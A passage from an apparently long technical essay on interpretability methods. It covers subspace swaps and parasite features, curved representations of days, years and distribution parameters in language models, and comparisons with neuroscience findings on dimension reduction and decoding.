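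Finding no effect from swapping the whole state isn't conclusive either, because redundancy can hide a part that the network reads, as in the refusal network with three copies of x. The first step of the check handles that example by also swapping a second part of the sentence, but it would miss an effect that appears only when three or more parts are swapped at once. Tanyel and Ayvaz also tested only base models, not models trained to follow instructions.

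### Activations outside their normal range

Both parts of a swapped activation come from real runs, but their combination may never occur in a real run. In the toy network, the second unit is zero on every input, and the swap along v sets it to 1. Makelov and colleagues found that a swap in GPT-2 also pushed activations off their usual distribution. After the swap, the MLP's output strongly separated the two name orders, in the opposite way from normal, along a direction that later attention heads read.

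Such a shift can be harmless. According to Sutter and colleagues, Grant and colleagues distinguish changes confined to dimensions that don't affect the output from "pernicious" ones that activate pathways the model wasn't using. You can't tell which kind has occurred from the length of the change. A subspace swap never moves an activation further than copying the whole state does, but it can still leave the activation in an unusual place.

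Even whole-state patching can create unusual combinations across positions. In Pythia-410m, Tanyel and Ayvaz copied the activations at the adjective and verb from one review into another, leaving the other positions unchanged. This moved the answer about 20% further than replacing the entire review. The copied activations were normal, but the later layers received a mixture of two reviews.

### Parasite features

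A subspace can also mislead without including a dormant direction. Sutter and colleagues describe "parasite features", which combine a direction that separates inputs with an unrelated direction that steers outputs. Both can be active in ordinary use. For example, a model may represent whether a subject is "man" or "woman", and separately whether the next verb should be singular or plural. If a swap used the difference in gender to change the number direction, the model would seem to choose singular or plural verbs based on the subject's gender.

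Ordinary DAS limits this trick because it reads and writes along the same direction. A more general linear map can use a vector r to read and a different vector u to write:

h′ = h_b + (r·(h_s − h_b))u, with r·u = 1.

The condition r·u = 1 ensures that the new activation has the source's score on r, but u can still contain any amount of a direction s perpendicular to r. Suppose r measures gender, with scores of −1 and +1, and s controls the verb's number, with the verb becoming plural when the score on s rises by 3. If u = r + 2s, swapping in the other gender adds 2r + 4s, which is enough to make the verb plural. If the same direction were used both to read the score and to change the activation, the swap could raise the score on s by at most 1.

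Sutter and colleagues prove that such a map exists whenever the two directions separate inputs and outputs clearly enough. They prove a similar result for ordinary DAS, under stricter conditions. In their experiments, they made DAS only slightly more flexible by adding a general linear map on two dimensions after the usual rotation. In Pythia-1b, this was enough to make the subject's gender control the verb's number. In Llama-3.1-8B, it let the topic of a review, food or entertainment, control whether the model called the review positive. The intended label became 37 times as probable relative to the other one, even though the adjectives that should determine the label stayed equally favourable.

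The carry in addition is a more serious case than those two hypotheses, which are implausible. Llama-3.1-8B answers over 99% of two-digit sums correctly, and it could plausibly use a carry variable to do so. Ordinary DAS couldn't find one, but the more flexible version did, and swapping it changed the answer by 10 as predicted.

Sutter and colleagues then trained the same method to make the carry change the answer by 1 instead of 10, then by 2, and so on up to 9. It succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every number. Correct addition never involves a carry worth 7, so the method's success with 10 is weak evidence that the model uses the carry they found.

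Removing the two dimensions found for the carry left accuracy on addition at 98.8%, compared with 99.1% without any removal and an average of 99.12% after removing random pairs of dimensions. Later layers might have repaired some of the damage, but the model evidently doesn't depend much on this subspace. It may still compute a carry elsewhere or in a nonlinear form.

Sutter and colleagues mapped the two-dimensional subspace by moving activations to many points in it and recording the output at each. For real subject-verb agreement, a more faithful feature, singular and plural prompts already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. For the two parasite features they mapped, carry and gender, the prompts lay in a region where the output didn't change. The prompts differed along one diagonal, while the output changed along the other.

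### Why more flexible maps don't solve the problem

Extending DAS to nonlinear maps might catch a carry that the model stores along a curve and that ordinary DAS misses. The extended method transforms the activation with a reversible function, swaps some of the resulting coordinates, and reverses the transformation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without limits on this function, any algorithm can be matched to any network under fairly weak conditions. These include that different inputs produce different activations and that activations exist for all the outputs the algorithm needs.

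If every input produces a distinct activation, a sufficiently powerful transformation can identify the input, compute the algorithm's output, and select an activation that makes the network produce that output. The transformation then does the computation that the experimenter attributes to the network.

This also happens in practice. With nonlinear maps, language models with random weights reached 100% interchange accuracy on the task of choosing between two names. The smallest trained Pythia models also matched the algorithm, although they can't do the task. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough to reach a perfect score, so the complexity of the map might be informative even when the score isn't.

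A linear map can miss information that the model stores nonlinearly, while an unrestricted map can introduce information that the model doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Even a linear map can introduce information that the model doesn't use, as the parasite features show.

### What makes a swap convincing

A high score on held-out pairs is necessary but not enough, since the absurd carries also scored high. Patching the whole state at the same site should also move the output in the predicted direction. The same search, with the same flexibility and amount of data, should fail when the hypothesis is false or the network has random weights.

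The swap should also change only the targeted variable. If the base and source runs have the same value for that variable, the answer should stay the same, and swapping an object's colour shouldn't change its size. Whole-state patching usually fails this requirement because it copies every property at once. A learned subspace can therefore be the better account of where a variable is stored, even if swapping it has no larger effect than patching the whole state.

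Researchers also need evidence from outside the swap to support the claim that the model uses the subspace. Ordinary activations should already differ along the part of the subspace that affects later layers, and erasing that part should harm the behaviour unless the model has another copy of the information. The evidence that the subspace for the cup's colour transfers is unusually good, but the subspace was trained to make the source's colour more probable, so whole-state patching and a test of a deliberately false hypothesis would be especially useful controls.

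## When is the representation curved rather than straight?

Most of the labels so far have had two values, such as refusing or complying, and one direction is enough to connect the average activations for the two values. When a variable has many values, such as the day of the week or the year a song came out, the activations can follow a curve as the value changes. Researchers call a smooth set of activations like this a manifold. A single direction describes a curve badly, but a small subspace may still contain the whole curve.

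### Three claims about shape

People use the word "linear" for at least three different claims:

1. A linear probe can read the variable's value from the activation.
2. The activations for all values lie in a small linear subspace.
3. These activations lie along a straight line, so that the same push raises the value from any starting point.

Suppose the activation for a value t is (t, cos t, sin t), which traces a helix. The first unit gives t exactly, and three dimensions contain the whole curve. But the curve isn't straight, and increasing only the first unit moves the activation off it.

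A circle is the simplest case. If the seven days of the week sit at equal angles on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0), then a day at angle θ has the activation (cos θ, sin θ). All seven points lie in a plane, but no straight line passes through them all. A linear probe can still pick out any one day. Along the direction that points at Monday, for example, Monday scores 1 and the other days score at most about 0.62.

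Curvature matters for steering because a straight path between two activations can pass through points the model never produces without steering. In this example, every ordinary activation has length 1, and two values 120 degrees apart are at (1, 0) and (−0.5, 0.87). The midpoint of the straight path between them is (0.25, 0.43), which has length 0.5, so the model never produces it without steering. The point halfway along the circle is (0.5, 0.87), which has the same angle but twice the length.

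A fixed steering vector also affects each day differently. The vector from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Thursday gives a point 1.76 from the centre, at an angle between Wednesday and Thursday, so the same vector that moves Monday forward by a day moves Thursday slightly back.

### Circles of days and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that need more than one dimension. They wanted to exclude planes that merely combine two separate properties, such as latitude and longitude, which can each have their own direction if they vary independently. They therefore count a feature as irreducible only if no rotation splits it into parts that are independent or that never occur together.

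Engels and colleagues looked for curved representations using sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. They grouped dictionary vectors that pointed in similar directions and looked at the part of the activation that each group rebuilt. In GPT-2, days, months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order, as did days and months in Mistral. They explain in a footnote that these features are still linear in the sense that they lie in a small subspace.

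They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months, and Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but correctly answered only 8 and 10, so a model can have the circles without being able to calculate with them.

In Mistral and Llama, they fitted a linear map to the day or month in the prompt to find the plane of the circle. At that word's token, they moved the activation to the point on the circle for another day or month and replaced everything outside the plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the whole activation from a prompt with the other day or month, so the plane is nearly sufficient at that token. But replacing the rest with an average also removes any other copy of the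 day or month, so the experiment doesn't show how much the model normally relies on the circle. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites later work by Feucht and colleagues, who concluded that Llama solves problems of this kind with base-10 addition and that a model can have such a circle without calculating with it.

Also in 2024, Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time, to repeat what they had read. The smallest networks learned "onion" representations, which store tokens from different positions at different scales instead of in different directions. It is as if a network stored the digits 3 and 7 as the single number 3.7. Anyone who knows the scales can recover both digits, but the digits don't have separate subspaces. Larger networks learned linear representations, so onion representations may be a solution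 for networks that are short of dimensions.

### Estimating a mean and a spread

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a truly continuous variable. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of integers drawn at random from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution, so its activations had to carry estimates of the mean and standard deviation.

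When the mean varied from 300 to 700 and the standard deviation stayed at 100, the average activations formed a curve. Varying the standard deviation from 20 to 200 with the mean at 500 gave a second curve. Linear probes could still tell nine means apart, with accuracy rising from 0.87 in the first layer to 0.99 in the last.

A probe trained to distinguish a mean of 300 from a mean of 350 did worse on pairs further along the curve. Sarfati and colleagues take this as a sign of curvature, but the same could happen on a straight line. A threshold between 300 and 350 puts 400 and 450 on the same side, so the probe can't separate them unless the threshold is also moved.

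The steering experiment is better evidence. Sarfati and colleagues took last-layer activations from lists with a mean of 300 and moved them towards the average activation for a mean of 700. The predicted mean rose as intended when they moved the activations in a straight line, but the predicted spread grew well beyond 100. The spread stayed much closer to 100 when they followed a smooth curve through the average activations for the means in between.

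The task itself doesn't require this curvature. To predict a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the model needs the logit for each number x to be

−(x − μ)²/2σ² = μx/σ² − x²/2σ² − μ²/2σ².

The last term is the same for every x, so it cancels in the softmax. With σ fixed, the rest changes linearly with μ. A model with exactly normal predictions could therefore represent all the means along a straight line just before the unembedding, and moving the activation along that line would not change the spread. The widening in Llama must come from some departure from this idealized case, perhaps in the tails of its predictions or in the rescaling before the unembedding.

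The model also makes wide predictions without any steering. When Sarfati and colleagues switched the mean of a list from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers, the predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the spread widened and took about 300 tokens to recover. Widening is a sensible response to conflicting evidence, so a wide prediction isn't necessarily unnatural for this model. The stronger objection to straight steering is that it changed the spread when the experimenter wanted to hold it fixed.

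An independent researcher repeated the study and obtained the same curves and the same difference between straight and curved steering, but could not reproduce one set of values. Sarfati and colleagues report that they could closely estimate the probe for an intermediate mean from the probes for other means. In the repeat, the cosine similarity between estimated and trained probes was much lower than they reported, even with the original code.

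The replication also found that one effect depended partly on the optimiser, the procedure that fits the probe weights. In the original, the probes for different means spanned more and more dimensions through the layers, then fewer at the last layer. When the researcher fitted them with L-BFGS instead of AdamW, this drop disappeared and a few dimensions were enough at every layer. This doesn't affect the main steering result, which uses average activations and no probes.

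### Steering along a curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on days, months, letters and ages. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the layer 28 activations for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve through the square roots of the model's average output probabilities. Ordinary distance between these square roots is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

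They made three comparisons between the curve and the straight path:

| Variable | Correlation of activation distance with output distance (curve / straight) | Departure from ordinary outputs when steering (curve / straight) | Fit to the activation curve, R² (optimised path / straight path) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.34 / 0.93 | 0.77 / 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.36 / 1.09 | 0.75 / 0.32 |
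| Letters | 0.999 / 0.71 | 2.42 / 6.95 | 0.78 / 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 / 0.36 | 5.21 / 13.49 | 0.47 / 0.24 |

The correlations, which involve no intervention, show that answers far apart along the activation curve also tend to have very different output probabilities. Straight-line distance predicts these differences less well.

To compare steering along curved and straight paths, Wurgaft and colleagues moved activations from one answer to another in 50 steps and measured how far the resulting probabilities were from the nearest point on the output curve. Steering along the curved path shifted probability through the neighbouring answers in order. On the straight path, probability jumped between answers that aren't neighbours, and near the midpoint, unrelated tokens sometimes got more probability than any single answer.

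The last column gives results for the reverse procedure, in which Wurgaft and colleagues searched for activations that would make the outputs follow the output curve. The path they found lay closer to the activation curve than the straight path did, though the fit for ages was only moderate.

Part of the advantage of steering along the curve comes from how the comparison is set up. Between Monday and Thursday, the curve passes through the model's average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, so it isn't surprising that the model answers Tuesday and Wednesday along the way. The curve in Sarfati and colleagues' experiment likewise passes through intermediate means. A path of straight segments from each day to the next would pass through the same averages, so comparing it with the curve would show how much the curvature itself contributes.

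Wurgaft and colleagues also tested an arrangement that the model can't have learned in training. They assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and prompted the model with a random walk over the grid. The model learned from the walk which words were neighbours, and its activations formed a curved sheet. Steering along one coordinate of the sheet mainly changed the row of the predicted word, and steering along the other mainly changed the column.

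They suggest that causal analysis should use positions along such curves as its units. They also suggest that fitting the curves to natural activations limits the freedom that makes unrestricted nonlinear alignment maps uninformative.

### A ring or seven points?

A smooth curve through the average activations for the seven days of the week is partly a guess, because the data don't determine what lies between the averages. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that positions between the days are meaningful. In Mistral, "very early on Tuesday" moved the activation towards Monday, and "very late" moved it towards Wednesday. But Gupta and colleagues tested whether the spaces between days carry information and concluded that the ring is better described as seven separate states.

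They first repeated the steering at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B. Equal steps around the ring changed the output little near each day and a lot between days. They also measured how strongly small changes at layer 2 affected layer 28. The effect was smallest at the seven days, and the regions of low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards from the ring like spokes. Earlier studies had found low sensitivity around the activations that models ordinarily produce, which suggests that models do not ordinarily produce the activations between the spokes.

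Steering at layer 28 did give smooth changes, as Wurgaft and colleagues had found. This layer is close enough to the output that changes in the activation affect the logits fairly directly, so moving the activation gradually will shift probability gradually, whether or not the intermediate activations represent anything.

Gupta and colleagues then looked for inputs that might fill the gaps between days. Time of day shifted activations around the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. They also gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and steered its activations along the ring, up to halfway to the next day. This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving the activations the same distance along the part of the early–late difference that lies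 outside the ring's plane changed it by 1.8 hours in one direction and 1.1 in the other. The model therefore has a representation of the time of day that it can use, but this lies almost entirely outside the plane.

Uncertainty about the day didn't fill the gaps between days on the ring either. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation mostly stayed near the line from the ring's centre to one of the two days. When both days were equally likely, it lay 21–27% closer to the centre than when the sentence was certain. Points inside a real ring can therefore occur naturally, unlike in the idealised circle, but they seem to represent doubt about one day rather than a day halfway between two.

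In web text, the words before a day's name mostly moved the activations for all seven days together. This scattered the activations for each day widely and made web text look like an exception at first. Gupta and colleagues removed the shared shift by replacing the final day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracting the average of the seven versions. The scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius, leaving seven clear clusters.

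These results weaken the case for a continuous ring, but not the case for a plane. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that part of the sensitivity pattern arises because there are seven weekday tokens, although some of it remained when they excluded those tokens from the output. They also point out that days are naturally discrete, so colours or years might behave differently.

The best-fitting shape can depend on the question the model is asked. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026) compared several candidate shapes. For each one, they learned a linear projection into three dimensions whose distances matched the shape. They scored the projections on held-out prompts that described what three people did and on which dates. In all three of their main models, a circle fitted the dates best when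 the question was who acted first. When the question was about the season, separate clusters fitted best.

Adding noise to the fitted subspaces harmed the models' answers, while adding the same noise to random subspaces had a negligible effect. Tiblias and colleagues conclude that the models use the manifolds. However, noise in a subspace destroys the information there whatever its shape, so this result is evidence that the models use the subspace but gives little evidence about whether they use the circle.

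### Finding a curve for years

Years offer a finer test than days because they have many more values. The Manifold Probe, which Modell applied to release dates and places in Llama 2-7b, doesn't assume that the year itself is what the activations encode. It works in two steps:

1. Find the function of the year that a weighted sum of the activation predicts best, then the next best function uncorrelated with the first, and so on.
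2. For each function, regress the activations on it to find the direction along which they change with it.

For points spread evenly around a circle, this method would recover cos θ and sin θ as the functions and the two axes of the plane as the directions. The two steps again separate the weights used for reading (filters) from the vectors that are added (patterns). For each year, multiplying each function's value by its direction and adding the results gives one point in activation space. The points for all the years form the curve.

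In Llama, the most predictable function was close to the year itself, which explains why ordinary probes for the year work. Several other functions were predictable too. Rotating the first five to make them easier to interpret gave functions that roughly separated the decades, although their R² on held-out titles was only 0.34 to 0.44. For places, many of the rotated functions picked out individual American states.

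Modell then prompted the model to complete the release years of 1,400 works. At the last token of each title, Modell added 100 times the curve's vector for a target year and measured the probability that the model gave a year within two years of the target. Adding the vector around layers 8 and 14 raised this probability most, while adding it at layer 20 or later left the probability at its normal level. Except for targets in the 1950s, adding the vector barely affected whether the model answered with a year at all.

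The model's response to the vectors on the curve therefore varies with the target year. But Modell compared the steered model only with the unsteered one, so the experiment doesn't show that steering along the curve works better than steering along a straight line through the years.

### How much survives of the linear methods?

The curves in these language-model results all fit into a modest number of dimensions, so none of the results is evidence against subspaces. For days of the week, this is partly guaranteed, because seven averages always fit within six dimensions. But Engels and colleagues needed only two of those dimensions to change the answer almost as much as the whole activation did, which was not guaranteed. Modell also regards curved manifolds as compatible with the linear representation hypothesis, because their shape determines which functions of the variable a linear probe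 can read.

Many linear methods also never produce activations between two values. Swapping the activation's component in the plane of the weekday circle for the source's moves it directly to the source's day. Linear erasure makes the averages for all seven days equal, which removes the circle whatever its shape. Even steering from Monday to Thursday along a straight line ends at the same activation as steering along the curve, and only the intermediate activations differ.

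Curvature causes problems when someone applies one fixed vector from many starting points, stops steering partway, or reduces the variable to a single score. A monitor that used only the direction pointing at Monday would give Tuesday and Sunday the same score. Adding a second direction distinguishes them without a nonlinear method. But in Llama-3.2-1B, changing the mean while holding the spread fixed required following the curve.

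It is unclear how often this matters for the behaviours that safety researchers care about. The demonstrations concern things whose order or layout is known in advance: days, months, letters, ages, years, places and the parameters of a distribution. Wurgaft and colleagues name refusal, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and persuasion as concepts still to test. Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable multi-dimensional features and couldn't tell whether few exist or their search had missed them.

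The usual experiments on refusal couldn't have found a curve, because they compare only two average activations, and any two points lie on a line. To look for a curve, researchers would need graded labels, such as how often the model refuses each request over many samples. They could then check whether the average activation for requests the model refuses half the time lies on the line between the averages for requests it always refuses and requests it never refuses.

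## How do a model's units differ from recorded neurons?

Neuroscientists also look for a few informative dimensions in large recordings, and they disagree about what those dimensions show. *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction* (Humphries, 2020) separates two positions. The weak principle is that reducing thousands of neurons to a few dimensions is a convenient way to describe their activity. The strong principle is that those few dimensions are the signal the circuit works with, carried jointly by many unreliable neurons.

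The strong principle is close to the claim that a model uses a subspace on ordinary inputs. Evidence about brains could therefore be relevant to models, but only where brains and models are alike.

### Why a brain might work in few dimensions

Several observations fit the strong principle. Neurons tend to fire together, so a population produces far fewer patterns than independent cells would. Destroying a few neurons often changes little. In the sea slug *Aplysia*, Humphries and colleagues needed only five to eight dimensions to account for 80% of the variance in the motor system during an escape gallop, and adding more dimensions did not improve their prediction of the motor output.

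Briggman and colleagues stimulated a cluster of leech neurons, which responded with the activity pattern of either swimming or crawling. Some cells fired very differently in the two cases, but exciting or inhibiting them didn't change which pattern followed. The researchers then chose the cell that contributed most to separating the two patterns in a low-dimensional description of the whole population. Inhibiting it made swimming much more likely, and exciting it made crawling more likely. Humphries praises the example but cautions that changing one cell can alter activity elsewhere, so the effect doesn't prove that the circuit computes with the low-dimensional signal.

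Other findings are hard to reconcile with the strong principle. When researchers showed 2,800 images to mice, the responses of about 10,000 neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) did not fit into any clearly defined small subspace. Mouse cortex has at least 117 types of neuron, even though simulated networks can reproduce low-dimensional activity without such variety. Some sensory neurons time their spikes to within tens of microseconds, which seems unnecessary if only a shared signal matters. Humphries concludes that the brain probably uses few dimensions for things like movement and heading and many for vision.

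One argument for the strong principle is that a brain might spread a few-dimensional signal over many neurons because cells die and synapses fail. This doesn't apply to language models, because their units don't fail when the model runs. A network can also store more properties than it has units, so it can benefit from packing many signals into its units instead of spreading a few across them. A language model's whole activation is therefore unlikely to be low-dimensional, but a single behaviour might still depend on only a few dimensions.

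### What researchers can observe and change

| | Language model | Brain |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every unit at every layer and token | About 10,000 of half a million neurons in mouse V1, or tens of about 50 million in a monkey's primary motor cortex |
| Repeatability | The same input gives the same activations, apart from rounding | Spikes vary between identical trials |
| Edits | Any chosen direction, at one layer and token | Drugs and electrodes usually affect many cells at once |
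| Order of events | A fixed sequence of layers, repeated for each token | Continuous activity with feedback between regions |
| Wiring | Every weight is available | Mostly unknown |

Noise makes it hard for neuroscientists to decide which dimensions to discard. Dimension reduction usually keeps the activity that neurons share and treats the rest as noise. This would discard any "soloist" neurons, whose activity is largely independent of the others', even though modelling suggests that in visual cortex they may respond most consistently to a stimulus. In a language model, small variations in an activation are reproducible, so a researcher can check whether they affect the output, though they may still be irrelevant to the behaviour.

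Neurons fire in continuous time, so researchers must divide a recording into time-steps before they can count its dimensions. Humphries shows that shorter steps usually give a higher count, because fewer neurons fire together within a millisecond than within a second. In one recording of about 10,000 V1 neurons, divided into half-second steps, 128 linear dimensions accounted for about 86% of the variance. Shorter steps might have required more dimensions, though a nonlinear method might need fewer.

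Researchers decide which layer and token positions of a transformer to include, although they have no time-step to choose. Averaging over a response's tokens can hide a signal that appears at only one of them, much as a long time-step can hide the order of spikes.

### Neurons, MLP units and residual coordinates

A neuron is a physical cell that sends spikes to other cells through its own connections. A weighted sum of two neurons' activity has no connections of its own, although a third neuron that receives input from both may compute it. It is therefore natural to describe a brain recording with one axis per neuron.

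Researchers call a set of axes a privileged basis if something about the network gives those axes a role that rotated ones wouldn't have. The hidden units of an MLP are the clearest case in a transformer, because a nonlinear function acts on each unit separately. For example, if two hidden units have the values (1, −1) and the function replaces negative numbers with zero, the result is (1, 0).

If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees before applying the function, the values become (1.41, 0), which the function leaves unchanged. Rotating back then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0), so rotating the axes has changed what the network computes. This makes training more likely to line properties up with single units, but doesn't guarantee it, and many MLP neurons still respond to several unrelated concepts.

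No such function acts on the residual stream. Each layer reads it by multiplying the activation h by some matrix W and adds its output through another matrix V. If we rotate the stream with a matrix R, we can replace W with WRᵀ and V with RV. The layer then receives

(WRᵀ)(Rh) = Wh,

the same as before. The tables that convert tokens to vectors and vectors to token scores need the same correction. The rescaling before each layer doesn't prevent this, because a rotation leaves the vector's length unchanged and the next matrix can absorb any weights attached to single coordinates. (Some models also subtract the average coordinate, but the matrices can absorb that too.) The rotated model gives the same answers, even though every residual coordinate has a new value.

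Unlike a neuron, a residual coordinate can be an arbitrary axis, so claims about how many coordinates hold a property need particular care. For example, rotating BERT's activations could change how many units Hernandez and Andreas's part-of-speech probes needed, but not how many dimensions.

In practice, training makes the original axes somewhat different from other directions. Anthropic's study of privileged bases found more extreme values along the model's own coordinates than along random directions, which would not be expected if the axes were arbitrary. The study ruled out the rescaling step and rounding errors, leaving the Adam optimizer as the most likely cause.

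Adam divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of that parameter's gradients. On the first step, this gives every parameter with a nonzero gradient an update of the same size. A gradient of (1, 0) moves one parameter by one step. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes (0.71, 0.71), and Adam moves both parameters by one step, a total distance of 1.41 steps. Ordinary gradient descent would make the same move in both cases. Adam can therefore favour the original axes even though the architecture doesn't. But extreme values in a coordinate aren't evidence that it stands for a concept.

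### Learning inside and outside a subspace

In *Neural constraints on learning*, Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014) tested whether a low-dimensional description captures a real limit on a brain. Two monkeys moved a cursor using only activity in their motor cortex. A computer recorded spikes on 85 to 91 electrode channels, reduced them to ten dimensions, and converted the result into the cursor's velocity. The paper calls this ten-dimensional space the intrinsic manifold, but it was flat and so a subspace in the sense used above.

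Once a monkey could control the cursor, Sadtler and colleagues changed the conversion from neural activity to cursor movement in one of two ways. A change within the manifold kept the ten usual patterns of joint activity but made them move the cursor differently. A change outside the manifold required patterns that the neurons did not normally produce.

The monkeys regained good control when the change was within the manifold (42 sessions) but stayed impaired when it was outside (54 sessions). When the original conversion returned, performance dipped briefly, but only after changes within the manifold, as expected if the monkeys had learned something and had to undo it. Sadtler and colleagues matched the two kinds of change for initial difficulty, for the angle between the old and new conversions, and for how much individual channels would have to change, so none of these explains the difference.

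The subspace therefore predicted what the monkeys could learn within a few hours. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to the recordings, because the experimenters changed the task and observed the consequences. However, it only concerns which patterns the neurons could produce. A computer moved the cursor using a readout that the experimenters had chosen, so the experiment doesn't show which dimensions affect the monkeys' own muscles or other brain regions. Sadtler and colleagues suggest that the subspace might expand or rotate with several days of practice.

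Edits to a language model don't have this limit, because a researcher can write any activation into the residual stream, including one that no prompt would produce. The model's response to an edit therefore doesn't show that the model could reach the edited state without it.

### Activity that doesn't drive the muscles

A monkey's motor cortex becomes active well before the monkey moves. In 2014, Kaufman and colleagues proposed that this early activity changes in ways that cancel out in the signal sent to the muscles, so the monkey holds still. *Cortical activity in the null space* (2017), a commentary on their paper, describes this as a hypothesis about how groups of neurons prepare a movement without starting it too early.

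Suppose a muscle responds to the sum of two neurons' firing rates. If one neuron speeds up by 10 spikes per second and the other slows down by 10, the sum stays the same. The direction (1, −1) is therefore output-null, meaning that changes along it don't affect the muscle, while (1, 1) is output-potent. Kaufman and colleagues found that firing-rate changes during preparation largely cancelled in this way. They also found evidence that the same mechanism limits how much preparatory activity passes from one motor region to another.

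*Preparatory activity and the expansive null-space* (2024), a review of this work, describes output-null factors as essential to the overall computation even though they don't drive movement directly. Cortex can turn the prepared pattern into an output-potent one when the movement begins.

A direction in a transformer's residual stream may likewise have no direct effect on the token scores, but a later layer can read it and write something that does. By contrast, a direction in an MLP's hidden units has no further effect if the output weights map it to zero. Researchers can calculate these null directions from the known weights, whereas Kaufman and colleagues had to estimate theirs from recordings.

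### A decision signal that monkeys can do without

*Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (Katz, Yates and colleagues, 2016) describes what may be the most instructive brain experiment for anyone who trains probes. Monkeys watched a moving pattern and reported its overall direction by looking at one of two targets. Katz and colleagues recorded from the middle temporal area (MT), which responds to visual motion, and the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), where activity ramps up or down as evidence for a choice accumulates.

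They used choice probability to measure how well each neuron predicted the choice. Choice probability is an AUROC computed on trials with identical stimuli, so a neuron can't score well just by responding to the motion. They then injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into one area at a time, silencing a region with an estimated radius of 2.5 mm.

| Area | Average choice probability | Change in sensitivity to motion after silencing |
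|---|---|---|
| MT | 0.54 | −68.5% (6 sessions) |
| LIP | 0.70 | −3.7% (21 sessions, p = 0.16) |

LIP predicted the monkeys' choices better than the other area did, but the monkeys could do the task without it. The drug did take effect in LIP, since it made the monkeys less likely to pick targets on the affected side when they could choose freely. Katz and colleagues found no sign that the monkeys compensated within or across sessions, although they couldn't rule out that other areas were already serving the same function in parallel.

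A later paper, *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, reports that silencing parietal cortex does impair decisions, and that compensation occurs on two time scales. It describes the results of interfering with LIP as mixed and cites a study in which electrical stimulation of LIP slightly biased choices. Katz and colleagues point out that stimulation can also activate connected areas. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* notes that silencing LIP on one side biased choices in some studies and had no effect in another. LIP activity predicts choices and stimulating LIP can change them, but it is still unsettled whether monkeys normally depend on LIP to make them.

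Feedback is one possible reason for LIP's high choice probability. *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons may be misrepresented* warns that such correlations can come from top-down signals, in which case a neuron reflects the choice without contributing to it. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* tries to separate causal from noncausal signals by measuring choice probability in MT and another visual area before and after silencing local spikes.

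In a transformer, an activation at layer 10 can't contain feedback from layer 20 at the same token, so a probe that reads the end of a prompt can't be detecting an answer the model has already chosen. This no longer holds once the model starts generating text, because each token it produces becomes part of its input. A probe on a finished response can easily detect the consequences of a mistake, as Liu's probe for overthinking may have done.

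On the other hand, models lack the control that makes choice probability useful. The activation at the end of a prompt is the same every time the prompt is repeated, so it can't explain why sampled answers differ. A probe at that position can only succeed by using differences between prompts, which may include topic, wording or length. Activations do differ between runs of the same prompt once sampling has begun, but by then the text differs too.

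### The decoder's dictum

Many neuroscientists assume that if they can decode something from brain activity, the activity represents it. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) call this the decoder's dictum in *Decoding the Brain* and argue that it is false. The usual defence of the dictum is that a brain must be able to decode its own signals, and a downstream neuron adds up weighted inputs much as a linear classifier does. If a linear classifier can decode the information, then, it should be in a form the brain can use.

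Ritchie and colleagues reply that a classifier's form doesn't determine which information it finds. They call linear classifiers "informationally greedy" because they use any difference between conditions, whether or not the brain does. In one brain-scanning study, a classifier identified the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from V1 but only 65% from MT. Yet most MT neurons encode the direction of motion, while fewer than half of V1 neurons are sensitive to motion. A small bias in how V1 responds to direction appears to explain the difference in accuracy.

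Failure to decode information is also weak evidence that the information is absent. Scans of monkeys' anterior face-processing regions did not reveal which face the animal was seeing, although recordings of single neurons there showed that the information was strongly present.

Ritchie and colleagues argue that the dictum fails even when the decoded information predicts behaviour. A region can carry information that reliably correlates with what the brain uses, even if the brain never uses the information in that region. Successful prediction also leaves the format of the information uncertain. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulation that decoded the binary form of numbers from their decimal features, which was possible because one form maps systematically to the other.

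Some problems with decoding are specific to brain scans. Each measurement in a scan covers many neurons, so a classifier may succeed because of how the scanner blurs them together. Model activations have no such blur. The inference from decoding to representation is also easier to defend for transformers, because the next layer could read a linearly decodable property in one step. But it may not do so, and in both brains and models a linear classifier can use any information that separates the classes, even if the system itself doesn't use it.

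### Similar scores, different organisation

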